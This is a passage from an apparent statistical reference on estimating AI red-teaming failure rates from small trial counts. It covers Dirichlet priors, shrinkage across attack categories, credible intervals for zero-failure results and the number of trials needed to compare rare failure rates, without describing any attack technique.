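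The table gives the change in total squared error, compared with the raw frequencies, for the two prior means above.

| Prior strength | Similar system | Weaker predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −12% | −5% |
| 5 | −25% | +11% |
| 10 | −41% | +71% |
| 30 | −62% | +384% |

The earlier formula gives a best strength of 59 for the similar system and 1.6 for the weaker predecessor. A strength of 2 is safe with either, but it loses most of the benefit of a good prior mean.

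The tester does not know the best strength, but may have a view on how much systems change between versions. If the refusal rate typically changes by about d from one version to the next, setting its prior variance, t(1 − t)/(s + 1), to d² gives

s = t(1 − t)/d² − 1.

With an old refusal rate of 85%, a typical change of five points gives a prior strength of 50, and a typical change of ten points gives 12. With the weaker predecessor's refusal rate of 60% and a typical change of thirty points, the strength is 1.7, close to the best value. If the old test was small, its sampling error adds t(1 − t)/m to the variance, where t is the old refusal rate and m is the number of trials in the old test. With thirty trials, this lowers the strength of 12 to about 8.

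Lowering the prior's strength does not correct its mean. A tester who knows that the developer has since added a filter against the attack can do better by raising the prior mean for refusals, if there is some evidence of how much the filter helps.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri and co-authors used simulations to test the effect of old data. They simulated eight models answering thirty questions, with average success rates from 30% to 75%. They created updated versions by drawing new success probabilities from slightly altered distributions, and repeated this 50,000 times for each setting. An update changed the models' order about 86% of the time, usually only slightly. They estimated an updated model's success rate by combining a uniform prior, some trials of the new model, and 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 trials per question of the old one.

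They measured how closely the estimated ranking of the updated models matched the true one. Old trials improved the ranking when there were few new ones. But with 16 old trials per question, the ranking eventually became worse than with none as new trials were added. Using no old trials means starting from a uniform prior, which gives the same ranking here as raw frequencies, so these results also compare old trials with raw frequencies.

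Squared error follows the same pattern. With the prior mean from the similar system above, a prior of strength 200 lowers the error in tests of up to 144 trials and raises it in longer ones, according to the earlier break-even formula. A team that keeps adding trials should therefore check whether a prior it chose for a short test still makes sense.

The simulation is a limited guide to red-teaming because it measures rankings instead of squared error, its success rates are far from the extremes, and it counts every old trial at full weight. Hariri and co-authors leave it to future work to give practical advice on how much old data to use.

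### Estimating the strength from the new trials

The new trials themselves contain some evidence about whether the prior mean is any good. Fienberg and Holland's method uses this evidence by putting the raw frequencies in place of the true rates in the formula for the best strength. In the running example, with 24 refusals in thirty trials and equal prior means, the squared raw frequencies sum to 0.6556. The estimated strength is

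(1 − 0.6556)/(0.6556 − 0.2) = 0.3444/0.4556 = 0.76.

This is a little weaker than the Perks prior. It gives estimates of 78.5% for refusals and 0.5% for unauthorised tool actions, which never occurred.

The method adapts the prior's strength to the system. With the sums in the formula set to their averages over repeated tests, the estimated strength is 0.29 for the mostly safe system, where the best value is 0.30, and 9 for the spread-out system, where the best value is 13.5. The second estimate is too low because sampling noise makes the raw frequencies look more uneven than the true rates.

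The calculation also automatically gives less weight to a bad prior mean. On the mostly safe system, it gives a strength of about 19 for the prior mean from the similar system and 1.5 for the one from the weaker predecessor. With thirty trials, however, it would give only about 29 even if the prior mean were exactly right, when the best strength would be infinite.

The method fails when every trial ends in a refusal. The numerator is then zero, so the strength is zero and the estimate is the raw frequency, however good the prior mean was. A tester who expects only refusals has to fix the strength in advance or estimate it from other data.

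### Sharing a prior between attack categories

A prior can come from other attack categories. Suppose a tester runs thirty trials in each of six categories, records only whether the system failed, and counts 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 9 failures. With a hierarchical prior, the tester treats the six true failure rates as draws from one distribution and estimates that distribution's mean and strength from all six counts.

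The mean is 16 failures in 180 trials, or 8.9%. To find the strength, the tester compares the variance of the six raw frequencies with the variance expected by chance. The sample variance is 0.01185. If all six true rates were 8.9%, sampling noise alone would produce a variance of 0.089 × 0.911/30 = 0.0027, less than a quarter of the observed variance. The rest reflects real differences between the attack categories.

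For a prior with mean t and strength s, the expected variance of the raw frequencies is

t(1 − t) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)/(s + 1)].

Setting this equal to 0.01185 gives s = 7.6. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) derive a similar estimate for groups of unequal size, also by subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance.

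Each attack category's estimate is then (x + 7.6 × 0.089)/(30 + 7.6). The table compares it with the raw frequency and with the estimate from a uniform prior on the two outcomes, applied to each category separately.

| Failures in 30 trials | Raw frequency | Separate uniform priors | Shared prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% |
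| 3 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 9.8% |
| 9 | 30.0% | 31.3% | 25.8% |

The uniform priors raise every estimate because they pull towards 50%. The shared prior pulls towards 8.9%, so it raises the low estimates and lowers the high ones. If the true rates were equal to the raw frequencies and the shared prior stayed fixed, using that prior would reduce the total squared error across the six categories by 19%.

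Six categories give only a rough estimate of the strength, though. Maximum likelihood, another common method, gives a strength of about 13 for the same counts and mean, which lowers the worst category's estimate to about 24%. Strengths of 3 and 20 are also compatible with the data and give estimates of 28.1% and 21.6%. A fully Bayesian analysis puts priors on both the mean and the strength and averages over the values that fit the data, so the final uncertainty includes the uncertainty about the strength.

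The method extends to more than two outcomes, with one prior mean per outcome and a single strength for all of them. The single strength can be a poor fit when some outcome rates vary more across attack categories than others. For example, refusal rates might be much the same across attack categories while data leaks happen almost entirely under prompt injection.

### The cost of pulling down the worst category

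The estimate drops most, from 30% to 25.8%, for the attack category that should worry a safety team most. Lowering it makes sense because the highest of several raw frequencies is usually high partly by luck. Even if all six categories had a true failure rate of 8.9%, the highest raw frequency would average about 16%.

But the correction is right only on average, and only for categories that resemble one another. With this prior held fixed, the estimate has lower squared error than the raw frequency if the category's true rate is between 1.7% and 35%. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate is eight percentage points too low on average, and its squared error is 46% higher than the raw frequency's.

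Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, warn of the same problem in fairness testing, where shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions. In Herlihy and colleagues' data on speech recognition, for example, five commercial systems made the most errors on Black men's speech and the fewest on white women's, and shrinkage moved both error rates towards the average. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, add that anyone who cares about only some of the groups should not minimise the average error over all of them.

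Penalising underestimates more heavily reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the penalty for an underestimate is nine times that for an overestimate, the best figure to report for the worst category is about 35% under the shared prior, compared with about 42% under a uniform prior on that category alone, so the shared prior still lowers the estimate by seven points.

Pooling therefore suits an overview of all attack categories better than a decision about one of them. If a release depends on the worst category, the team can publish that category's raw count next to the pooled estimate and run more trials on it. After 300 trials with the same 30% failure rate, a prior of this strength would lower the estimate by only half a percentage point.

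### When attack categories are too different to pool

Sharing a prior across attack categories makes sense if the tester, before seeing any counts, has no reason to expect the system to fail more often in one category than in another. If the developer has trained the system against role-play attacks but done nothing about prompt injection, a common prior mean would pull the prompt-injection estimate down towards rates that the tester already knew to be lower.

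In the example, the sixth category's unusual result makes the shared prior much weaker for the other five. Without the sixth category, the mean of the other five is 4.7%, and they vary slightly less than expected from sampling noise alone. The prior's estimated strength would then be infinite, and all five would get an estimate of 4.7%, including the category with no failures. With the sixth category included, the estimate for the category with no failures is 1.8%.

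Testers can account for differences between attack categories by grouping them before the test by how the attacks work, or by letting the prior mean depend on a known feature, such as whether the attack can reach the agent's tools. This is better than leaving out whichever category looks unusual and reporting its raw frequency, which exempts a high frequency from correction even when it is high by chance.

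The data can also help decide whether to pool results across tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) analysed success and failure on five tasks, using both separate models for each task and models that partly pooled the tasks. It chose a pooled model based on cross-validation, which checks how well each model predicts results that were not used to fit it.

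A test that finds no difference between groups is weaker support for pooling. In hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation across 32 patient groups in how often a model missed patients who needed follow-up care. They concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether performance differed. A red-teamer with a few dozen trials per attack category and low failure rates will often have the same problem.

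In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) developed a cross-validation score for comparing raw averages with several kinds of shrinkage. An ordinary score overstates each estimate's error because it includes the noise in the held-out results. Their version subtracts an estimate of that noise. They tested it on 68,371 user ratings of chatbot responses, split into 63 groups, by repeatedly sampling a tenth of the ratings. For the estimate selected with each score, the ordinary score gave an error four times the true value, while the corrected score gave 1.07 times. The estimates selected with the two scores were about equally good. However, the samples had about 108 ratings per group, and holding out a fifth of thirty trials leaves only six to check against.

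### How much shrinkage has helped in AI evaluations

Four studies compared shrinkage with raw averages on AI evaluations. Each treated the averages over a full, large dataset as the true values, then repeatedly drew small samples from it to measure how far each estimate was from those values.

They used normal distributions where this reference uses Dirichlet priors, but the estimates have the same form. Each is a weighted average of a group's raw average and a target. The weight on the target is v/(v + A), where v is the sampling variance of the raw average and A is the variance of the true rates around the target. For a yes/no outcome, v is p(1 − p)/n. If A is p(1 − p)/s, the weight is s/(n + s), as it is with a Dirichlet prior.

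| Study | What the groups were | Sample size | Error compared with raw averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Topics in multiple-choice tests of language models | 10, 20 or 50 questions per group | Squared error 19%, 16% and 14% lower |
| Herlihy and colleagues | 32 groups of hospital patients | 5,000 patients, with nearly half the groups under 25 | Lower, mostly in small groups |
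| Khodak and colleagues | Demographic groups in 50 US states and territories | A tenth of the census data | Typical absolute error halved |
| Kawano and colleagues | 34 types of benchmark task | About 27 questions per group | Root mean squared error down from 0.082 to 0.059 |

Much of the improvement came from shrinking the rates towards a well-informed target. Kawano and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. Shrinking the 34 accuracy rates towards a common average lowered the root mean squared error only from 0.0819 to 0.0804, a reduction of roughly 4% in squared error. At this sample size, using the best prior strength would give that improvement if that strength were about 1. When they instead shrank each rate towards a value predicted from how often earlier models had answered the same kind of question correctly, the error fell to 0.0675. The full method, which also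 used earlier models' results on individual questions and grouped related task types, lowered the error to 0.0594, a reduction of nearly half in squared error from the original 0.0819.

The nearest equivalent in red-teaming would be a record of how often each attack worked on earlier systems. Attack categories alone, like task types alone, might add little.

Fogliato and colleagues also used a predicted target. They tested four language models and based their predictions on the question text, the models' confidence and which model was answering. In their main experiment, which sampled groups in proportion to their size, shrinkage lowered the squared error by 30% on average. In the equal-sized samples, the benefit declined more slowly with sample size than it would with a fixed prior. A fixed prior that cut the error by 19% with ten questions per group would cut it by only about 4% with fifty,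 but they found a 14% reduction. One likely reason is that larger samples also improved the predictions. The set of groups also changed, because the experiment dropped any group with fewer questions than four times the sample size.

Earlier data from other users of the same system can also help. Khodak and colleagues studied clients who each test one model on their own data, and found that even one other client's results improved the estimates. On speech recognition data split into twenty tasks, their method reduced the typical error on every task by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The method needs only each group's average and size, so red teams could in principle share counts without sharing their attacks.

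Shrinkage sometimes increased the error. In Khodak and colleagues' census data, it did so for two of the fifty states and territories. In Fogliato and colleagues' work, it raised the mean squared error from 0.0010 to 0.0016 on the BIG-bench tasks that required an exact text match. The predictions for those tasks were very poor, with an error of 0.0195 on their own, and many of the groups were large enough that the raw averages were already accurate.

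Kawano and colleagues similarly found that relying too heavily on old results can increase error. One of their methods corrected each raw average using a single earlier model's answers at full weight, which raised the error from 0.082 to 0.106 when the earlier model specialised in mathematics. When they estimated the weight from the data instead, it was about a third and the error was 0.080.

### How close this comes to red-team outcomes

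None of the four studies estimated the rates of several outcome categories in a red-teaming test. Most of their measures were accuracy or error rates, which are often far from 0 and 100%, and the studies estimated a single average for each group instead of a set of rates that sum to one.

We also learn little from them about groups with no failures. Fogliato and colleagues estimated a group's sampling variance from its own results, as x/n × (1 − x/n)/n for accuracy. This variance is zero when x is zero, so their formula gives the target no weight and leaves the estimate at 0%. Kawano and colleagues excluded from the comparison any group whose sampled results all agreed, and removed one task type on which the model was always right. The Dirichlet prior avoids this problem, and gave 1.8% for the attack category without failures in the example above. Herlihy and colleagues and Khodak and colleagues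 also avoided it, by estimating one variance for all groups and dividing it by each group's size.

The studies also sampled at random, while red-teamers often choose attacks because they look promising. Kawano and colleagues sampled the chatbot ratings again, this time picking user-rejected responses about twice as often as the rest. The average was biased, and the bias did not shrink as the sample grew. A prior does not correct this bias unless it includes information about how the tester chose the attacks.

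Several groups have applied hierarchical models to evaluations that are closer to red-teaming, though without checking the estimates against known true rates. *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), pools results across tasks, domains and models. AISI applied it to one model on several benchmarks, to a comparison of two models, and to GAIA, a benchmark for agents. Many GAIA tasks were always solved or never solved, and a statistical model that let success rates vary between tasks fitted the results better than one that didn't. This is a useful precedent for attacks that nearly always work or nearly always fail, but the evidence is goodness of fit, and all three applications used public benchmarks.

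*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies a hierarchical model to four attacks from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, but it again excludes attacks that had never succeeded. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) models both jailbreak success and a five-level harm rating. Its harm model treats the levels as ordered, which a Dirichlet prior does not. The paper uses priors chosen to avoid strong shrinkage. It also reports raw success rates, but does not test whether these or the model's estimates are closer to the truth.

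As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare Dirichlet-prior estimates with raw frequencies on red-team outcome categories with known rates. A researcher could do this with existing methods. They could take a large set of labelled attacks, treat each category's share of the whole set as its true rate, draw thousands of samples of thirty, and measure the error of each estimate. The public competition with more than 250,000 attempts would be large enough if someone sorted the results into more categories than success and failure.

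## Credible intervals when failures are few or absent

Reporting an interval with an estimate shows how far off the estimate may be. After thirty trials with no failures, the raw frequency is 0% and the posterior mean under a uniform prior on two outcomes is 3.1%. But a system that fails in 8% of trials would still have no failures in thirty trials about one time in twelve. An interval gives the range of true rates that remain plausible, and when failures are few, its limits depend heavily on the method used to calculate it.

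### From the posterior to an interval

The posterior in the running example is a distribution over five rates at once. To get the distribution of a single rate, the tester merges the other four categories, which adds up their real and imaginary trials. The result is a beta distribution with parameters

x + s·t and n − x + s(1 − t).

The first parameter of the beta distribution counts the real and imaginary trials that had the outcome, and the second counts the rest. One of the thirty real trials ended in a data leak, so under the uniform prior on five categories the leak rate has a Beta(2, 33) distribution, with a mean of 5.7%.

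Any range that contains 95% of this distribution is a 95% credible interval. The equal-tailed interval leaves 2.5% of the probability below it and 2.5% above it, and runs from 0.7% to 15.3%. The highest-density interval is the shortest one and runs from 0.1% to 13.3%. A one-sided interval leaves 5% above it and runs from 0% to 13.2%.

The choice of interval matters most for an empty category. Unauthorised tool actions never occurred, so their rate has a Beta(1, 34) distribution, whose density is highest at zero. The highest-density and one-sided intervals both run from 0 to 8.4%. The equal-tailed interval runs from 0.07% to 10.3%, so it excludes a rate of zero even if the agent has no tool that could cause this failure. A one-sided interval makes more sense here. The equal-tailed interval does have an advantage over the highest-density interval, because it stays equivalent when the rate is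 converted to odds.

### Intervals without a prior

The textbook normal interval is

x/n ± 1.96 × √[(x/n)(1 − x/n)/n].

For the single data leak in thirty trials, the 95% Wald interval runs from −3.1% to 9.8%. With thirty trials, the lower limit is negative whenever there are one, two or three failures. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, which wrongly implies that thirty trials without a failure prove the system never fails.

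Wilson's 1927 interval avoids this by calculating the sampling error at each candidate rate instead of at the raw frequency. It includes every rate p within 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n] of the raw frequency x/n. When x is zero, the largest such p is 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 11.4% for thirty trials.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a candidate failure rate if, at that rate, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is below 2.5%, or the probability of a count at least as low is. For x failures in n attempts, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, take the lower limit from a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution and the upper limit from Beta(x + 1, n − x). This is like adding an imaginary non-failure to calculate the lower limit and an imaginary failure to calculate the upper one. The interval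 has at least 95% coverage at every true rate, but it is wider as a result.

| 95% two-sided interval | 1 failure in 30 | 0 failures in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | −3.1% to 9.8% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.6% to 16.7% | 0% to 11.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.1% to 17.2% | 0% to 11.6% |
| Uniform prior, two categories, equal-tailed | 0.8% to 16.7% | 0.1% to 11.2% |
| Uniform prior, five categories, equal-tailed | 0.7% to 15.3% | 0.1% to 10.3% |

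Agresti and Hitchcock report that the interval from a uniform prior on two outcomes lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval, as it does here. The Jeffreys interval approximates a narrower version of the Clopper–Pearson interval that counts only half the probability of the observed result.

Apart from the textbook normal interval, these methods perform similarly. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculated coverage over many true rates and sample sizes. Coverage of the nominal 95% Wilson interval was usually within 2.5 points of the target and fell to 89% at worst, with 11 trials and a true rate of 95%. Coverage of the closely related but slightly wider Agresti–Coull interval never fell below 92.5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) scored intervals on width and coverage together and found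 that Jeffreys and Wilson did best on simulated yes/no results. It recommends Wilson over Jeffreys only because its other methods are also non-Bayesian.

### No failures in thirty trials

A system with failure rate p gets through thirty trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the exact one-sided limit,

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

When n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This is the rule of three. A uniform prior on K categories gives a similar formula for any one empty category, with n + K − 1 in place of n. For n = 30, that is 31 with two categories and 34 with five.

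The table compares these limits with those from other priors. One of these priors is a "neutral" prior that adds a third of an imaginary trial to each of two outcomes. Kerman (2011) proposed it as a default in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*. The last column gives the probability that the failure never occurs in thirty trials if its true rate equals the limit.

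| Method | 95% upper limit | Chance of no failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 10.0% | 4% |
| Clopper–Pearson, one-sided | 9.5% | 5% |
| Uniform prior, two categories | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Uniform prior, five categories | 8.4% | 7% |
| Jeffreys prior, two categories | 6.2% | 15% |
| Neutral prior, two categories | 4.8% | 23% |
| Perks prior, five categories | 3.3% | 36% |
| Haldane prior | undefined | |

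If the true rate is just above a method's limit, every clean test produces a limit that is too low. A tester who wants the limit to hold in 95% of tests on any system therefore needs the last column to be 5% or less. The two-category uniform prior nearly meets this standard. The Perks prior falls well short of it. A category with a true rate of 3.4% would be empty in more than a third of tests, and each time the tester would report a limit of 3.3%.

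The five-category rows are for a single kind of failure. For the total failure rate, the uniform prior on five categories adds four imaginary failures, so the 95% upper limit after thirty refusals is 21%. This prior's upper limit is therefore below the exact method's for each kind of failure, but more than twice the exact limit for all kinds combined.

### Which prior suits a zero count

Default priors that give similar upper limits for most failure counts can give different ones when there are no failures. After 15 failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper limit is 64.3% under the two-category uniform prior and 64.6% under the Jeffreys prior. After no failures in 30 trials, the limits are 9.2% and 6.2%. In *The Prior Can Often Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood*, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) make the general point that a prior's effect depends on the data.

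*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that the rule of three comes from the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. Among the common default priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with it. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen favour the uniform prior, partly because weaker priors can have too much influence on results for rare events.

Their 2009 paper also notes that the rule of three limits the failure rate and is misread as a guarantee of at most three failures in a second test of the same size. The number of failures in that test also varies by chance. Under the uniform prior, thirty clean trials give a 94.7% probability of three or fewer failures in the next thirty and a 97.6% probability of four or fewer. The paper suggests a "rule of four" for predicting failures in a second test.

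Tuyl (2016), in *On the multinomial, priors and zero counts*, makes an exception to the uniform prior for tables with relatively many empty categories and proposes a method for them that allows some rates to be practically zero.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no default is acceptable. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. Symmetric default priors give upper limits from nearly zero to 1.8%, and all put half their probability on a reaction rate above 50%, which no doctor would believe. Winkler and colleagues instead set the prior mean at the old rate and assumed a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%. This gives a Beta(0.042,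 27.96) prior and an upper limit of 0.11%.

They also warn against using an upper limit as a cautious input to another calculation. In their example, a newborn tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The probability that the baby had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using the posterior mean from an informed prior. The supposedly cautious limit made the disorder look less likely. A red team could make the same mistake if it used an upper limit for a judge's false-alarm rate to decide whether a reported leak was real.

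But an informative prior can imply more than its author intended. The prior for the contrast agent gives about a 66% probability that the reaction rate is below one in a million, before anyone has tried the agent on a patient. Few doctors would believe that either. Kerman found a related problem in a similar clinical example, where two very different priors, one worth 29 patients and the other 157, had the same mean and the same 95% point. Judgments about those two values therefore did not determine the prior. Longford (2009), in *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors*, suggests asking experts a simpler question, whether certain borderline priors are plausible.

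Kerman's neutral prior is meant to avoid pulling the posterior to either side of the raw frequency. After one failure in 40 trials, it gives a 50.8% probability that the true rate is above the raw frequency, compared with 72.6% for the uniform prior, 57.0% for the Jeffreys prior and 37.3% for the Haldane prior. This balance holds for any count except zero or n. For a zero count, Kerman accepts that the limits come from the prior and are essentially arbitrary unless the prior contains real information, so the prior's neutrality is no reason to trust the 4.8% limit in the table.

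I think the choice of interval depends on who has to accept the result. Suppose an earlier version failed in 2% of trials, and the tester uses a prior with that mean and a strength of 10. Thirty trials of the new version without a failure then give an upper limit of 2.6%, compared with 9.2% from the uniform prior. The 2.6% limit is useful to a team that believes the old rate still applies. But if the new version fails in 5% of trials, 21% of 30-trial tests will have no failures, and the limit from each will be about half the true rate. An outside reader deciding whether to trust the system should also see the exact limit or the one from the two-category uniform prior.

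### Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova's simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on simulated evaluations of language models, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets, and they repeated the whole experiment five times. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate at 100 nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%.

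The comparison included five methods: the normal interval, the bootstrap (which resamples the observed results, in this case 10,000 times), Wilson, Clopper–Pearson, and an equal-tailed Bayesian interval from a uniform prior. The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the target coverage at all four sample sizes, and the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

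| Method | Coverage in small samples |
|---|---|
| Normal | Well below the target |
| Bootstrap | Well below the target |
| Wilson | Close to the target |
| Clopper–Pearson | Above the target |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | Close to the target |

Arithmetic alone shows why the normal interval fails. If true failure rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, every failure count from 0 to n is equally likely. When the count is 0 or n, the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. Its coverage therefore cannot exceed 50% with 3 questions, 82% with 10 or 94% with 30, whatever the nominal level. The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling identical results always gives identical results.

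The Bayesian interval's good result is weaker evidence than Wilson's, because the simulation drew its rates from the same uniform prior that the Bayesian interval assumes. Kerman notes that a credible interval then has exactly the stated coverage on average, at every sample size, so the Bayesian result was almost guaranteed, while Wilson's interval had no such advantage.

In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior for the interval but drew the true rates from other distributions, centred on 50%, 83% and 17%. The Bayesian intervals became too wide, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. They also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 datasets each, and found much the same behaviour. Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal interval. These checks are useful for ordinary benchmarks, but they included only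 two outcomes, and the rarest had a rate of 5%. They did not test failure rates near 1% or a prior on five categories.

Another experiment used groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage of text. Bowyer and colleagues drew each group's success rate from a beta distribution around the model's overall rate. The strength d of that distribution was also random, with an average of 1. Results on two questions in the same group have a correlation of 1/(d + 1), so d = 1 gives a strong correlation of 0.5.

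Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the groups had the right coverage across sample sizes. The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and simple Bayesian intervals, which all treated the questions as independent, did not. A normal interval with a standard correction for groups also failed. To calculate the Bayesian interval that modelled the groups, Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of overall rate and strength from the prior, weighted each pair by how well it predicted the group totals, and took percentiles of the weighted rates.

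This interval again had the advantage of assuming the model that generated the data. It stayed close to the target when the distribution of overall rates changed. But the distribution for d stayed the same, so the experiment did not test what happens when the assumed correlation is wrong. It does show that choosing Wilson over the normal interval is not enough if a red-teamer's thirty prompts are variations on five templates.

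### Coverage at a fixed true rate

A 95% credible interval has 95% coverage on average over systems drawn from the prior, but its coverage on a particular system can be much higher or lower. Suppose a system's true total failure rate is 10% and the tester runs thirty trials. Under the uniform prior on five categories, which has a mean failure rate of 80%, x failures give a Beta(x + 4, 31 − x) distribution for the total. With three failures, the equal-tailed interval includes 10%. With four, the interval's lower limit is 10.7%. The interval therefore covers the true rate only if there are three failures or fewer, which happens in 65% of tests.

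With a uniform prior on two categories, the posterior is Beta(x + 1, 31 − x), and the interval includes 10% for any count from zero to six, which gives 97% coverage. The two-stage prior described earlier is also uniform on the total failure rate, so it has the same coverage however many kinds of failure the tester lists. The two-category Jeffreys prior has 93% coverage because its interval excludes 10% when there are no failures or more than six.

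The five-category prior does even worse on safer systems. At a true failure rate of 5%, its coverage is 55%. The interval's lower bound is 3.3% when no trial fails and higher otherwise, so the interval never contains the true rate of a system that fails in 2% of trials.

Two-category priors have a milder version of this problem. Kerman reports that coverage near the boundaries occasionally falls to about 80% under the uniform prior and about 85% under the Jeffreys and neutral priors. For extremely small rates, coverage drops to zero because an equal-tailed interval always starts above zero. With thirty trials and the uniform prior, this happens at rates below about 0.08%. Reporting only an upper limit prevents this loss of coverage at very small rates.

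Kerman argues that average coverage matters more than worst-case coverage, for example to a regulator who sees a long series of drug trials. This is reasonable if the average is taken over cases like those the regulator will see. Kerman doubts that the uniform prior describes drug trials, because that prior puts too much weight on rates near 50%. The same objection applies to AI systems that refuse most attacks.

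### Several categories at once

If a team tests six attack categories independently and each interval has 95% coverage, the chance that at least one interval misses the true failure rate is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, compared with 5% for a single interval.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the intervals. With five outcome categories, each gets a 99% interval, and the posterior probability that all five intervals contain their true rates is at least 95%. In the running example, under the uniform prior, this widens the interval for data leaks from 0.7–15.3% to 0.3–19.9%. For unauthorised tool actions, the upper end rises from 10.3% to 14.4%. These intervals are slightly wider than necessary. A tester can narrow them by drawing thousands of sets of five rates from the Dirichlet posterior and finding the lowest level, common to all five intervals, at which 95% of the sets have every rate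 inside its interval.

For a combined rate, the tester should add the counts, not the interval limits. The combined rate of data leaks and unauthorised actions has a Beta(3, 32) distribution, and the upper limit of its interval is 19.7%. Adding the two separate upper limits gives 25.6%, which is too high because both rates are unlikely to be near their upper limits at once.

Drawing from the posterior also works for quantities that are not simple sums. Bowyer and colleagues put a uniform Dirichlet prior on four outcomes (true and false positives and negatives) and calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for each posterior draw. Intervals from these draws had close to the right coverage, while bootstrap intervals had too little. The true rates again came from the assumed prior. A red-teamer could use the same method to get an interval for the share of failures that are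 data leaks.

### Differences between two systems

Overlapping intervals do not show that two systems are equally safe. Suppose system A has no failures in thirty trials and system B has four in thirty. Under separate two-category uniform priors, the 95% intervals are 0.1–11.2% for A and 5.5–29.8% for B. These overlap, but the posterior probability that B has the higher failure rate is 97.4%. The 95% equal-tailed interval for the difference just includes zero, because that probability would have to exceed 97.5% for the interval to exclude it.

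To calculate that interval, the tester draws a rate for each system from its posterior, subtracts one from the other, and repeats this a few thousand times. Bowyer and colleagues found that the resulting interval had good coverage at every sample size, while the normal interval for the difference was far too narrow in small samples. They also tested an interval for the odds ratio from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables. That interval covered the true ratio too often, partly because it was sometimes infinitely wide. This happened in 6.5% of tests with 30 questions and 43.5% of those with 3.

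When both systems face the same attacks, their results are usually correlated, because some attacks are harder for both to resist. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this and found that a Bayesian model of the paired results gave narrower intervals than a separate posterior for each system. They consider separate posteriors a reasonable alternative that is easier to calculate.

Detecting a small difference between rare failure rates takes far more trials. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% harm rate from 0.5%. Bounding a single model's rate takes fewer, since 299 trials without a failure are enough to put the exact upper limit at 1%.

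### How much a clean result can show

An upper limit describes which rates fit a clean test. Kaur asks how far a clean test should change someone's mind about whether a system is risky or acceptable. Suppose the risky system fails at rate p and the acceptable one at half that rate. After n clean trials, the odds that the system is risky are multiplied by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

| Risky rate against acceptable rate | Effect of 30 clean trials on the odds of risk | Clean trials needed to divide the odds by 10 |
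|---|---|---|
| 20% against 10% | Divided by 34 | 20 |
| 10% against 5% | Divided by 5.1 | 43 |
| 1% against 0.5% | Divided by 1.16 | 458 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | Divided by 1.02 | 4,602 |

Thirty trials without a failure are good evidence against a failure rate of 10% or 20%, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a rare failure has become half as common. No choice of default prior can supply that missing evidence.

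The evidence needed depends on the starting odds and on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, a developer who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs enough evidence to divide the odds of the risky rate by 100. That takes 915 clean trials if the risky rate is 1%, and 86 if it is 10%.

A single failure can favour the safer hypothesis. Between failure rates of 10% and 5%, one failure in thirty favours 5% by a factor of 2.4, because a system with a 10% rate would usually fail more often. By Kaur's formula, a test of thirty with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one failure when the risky rate is above about 2.3%, and weaker evidence when it is below that.

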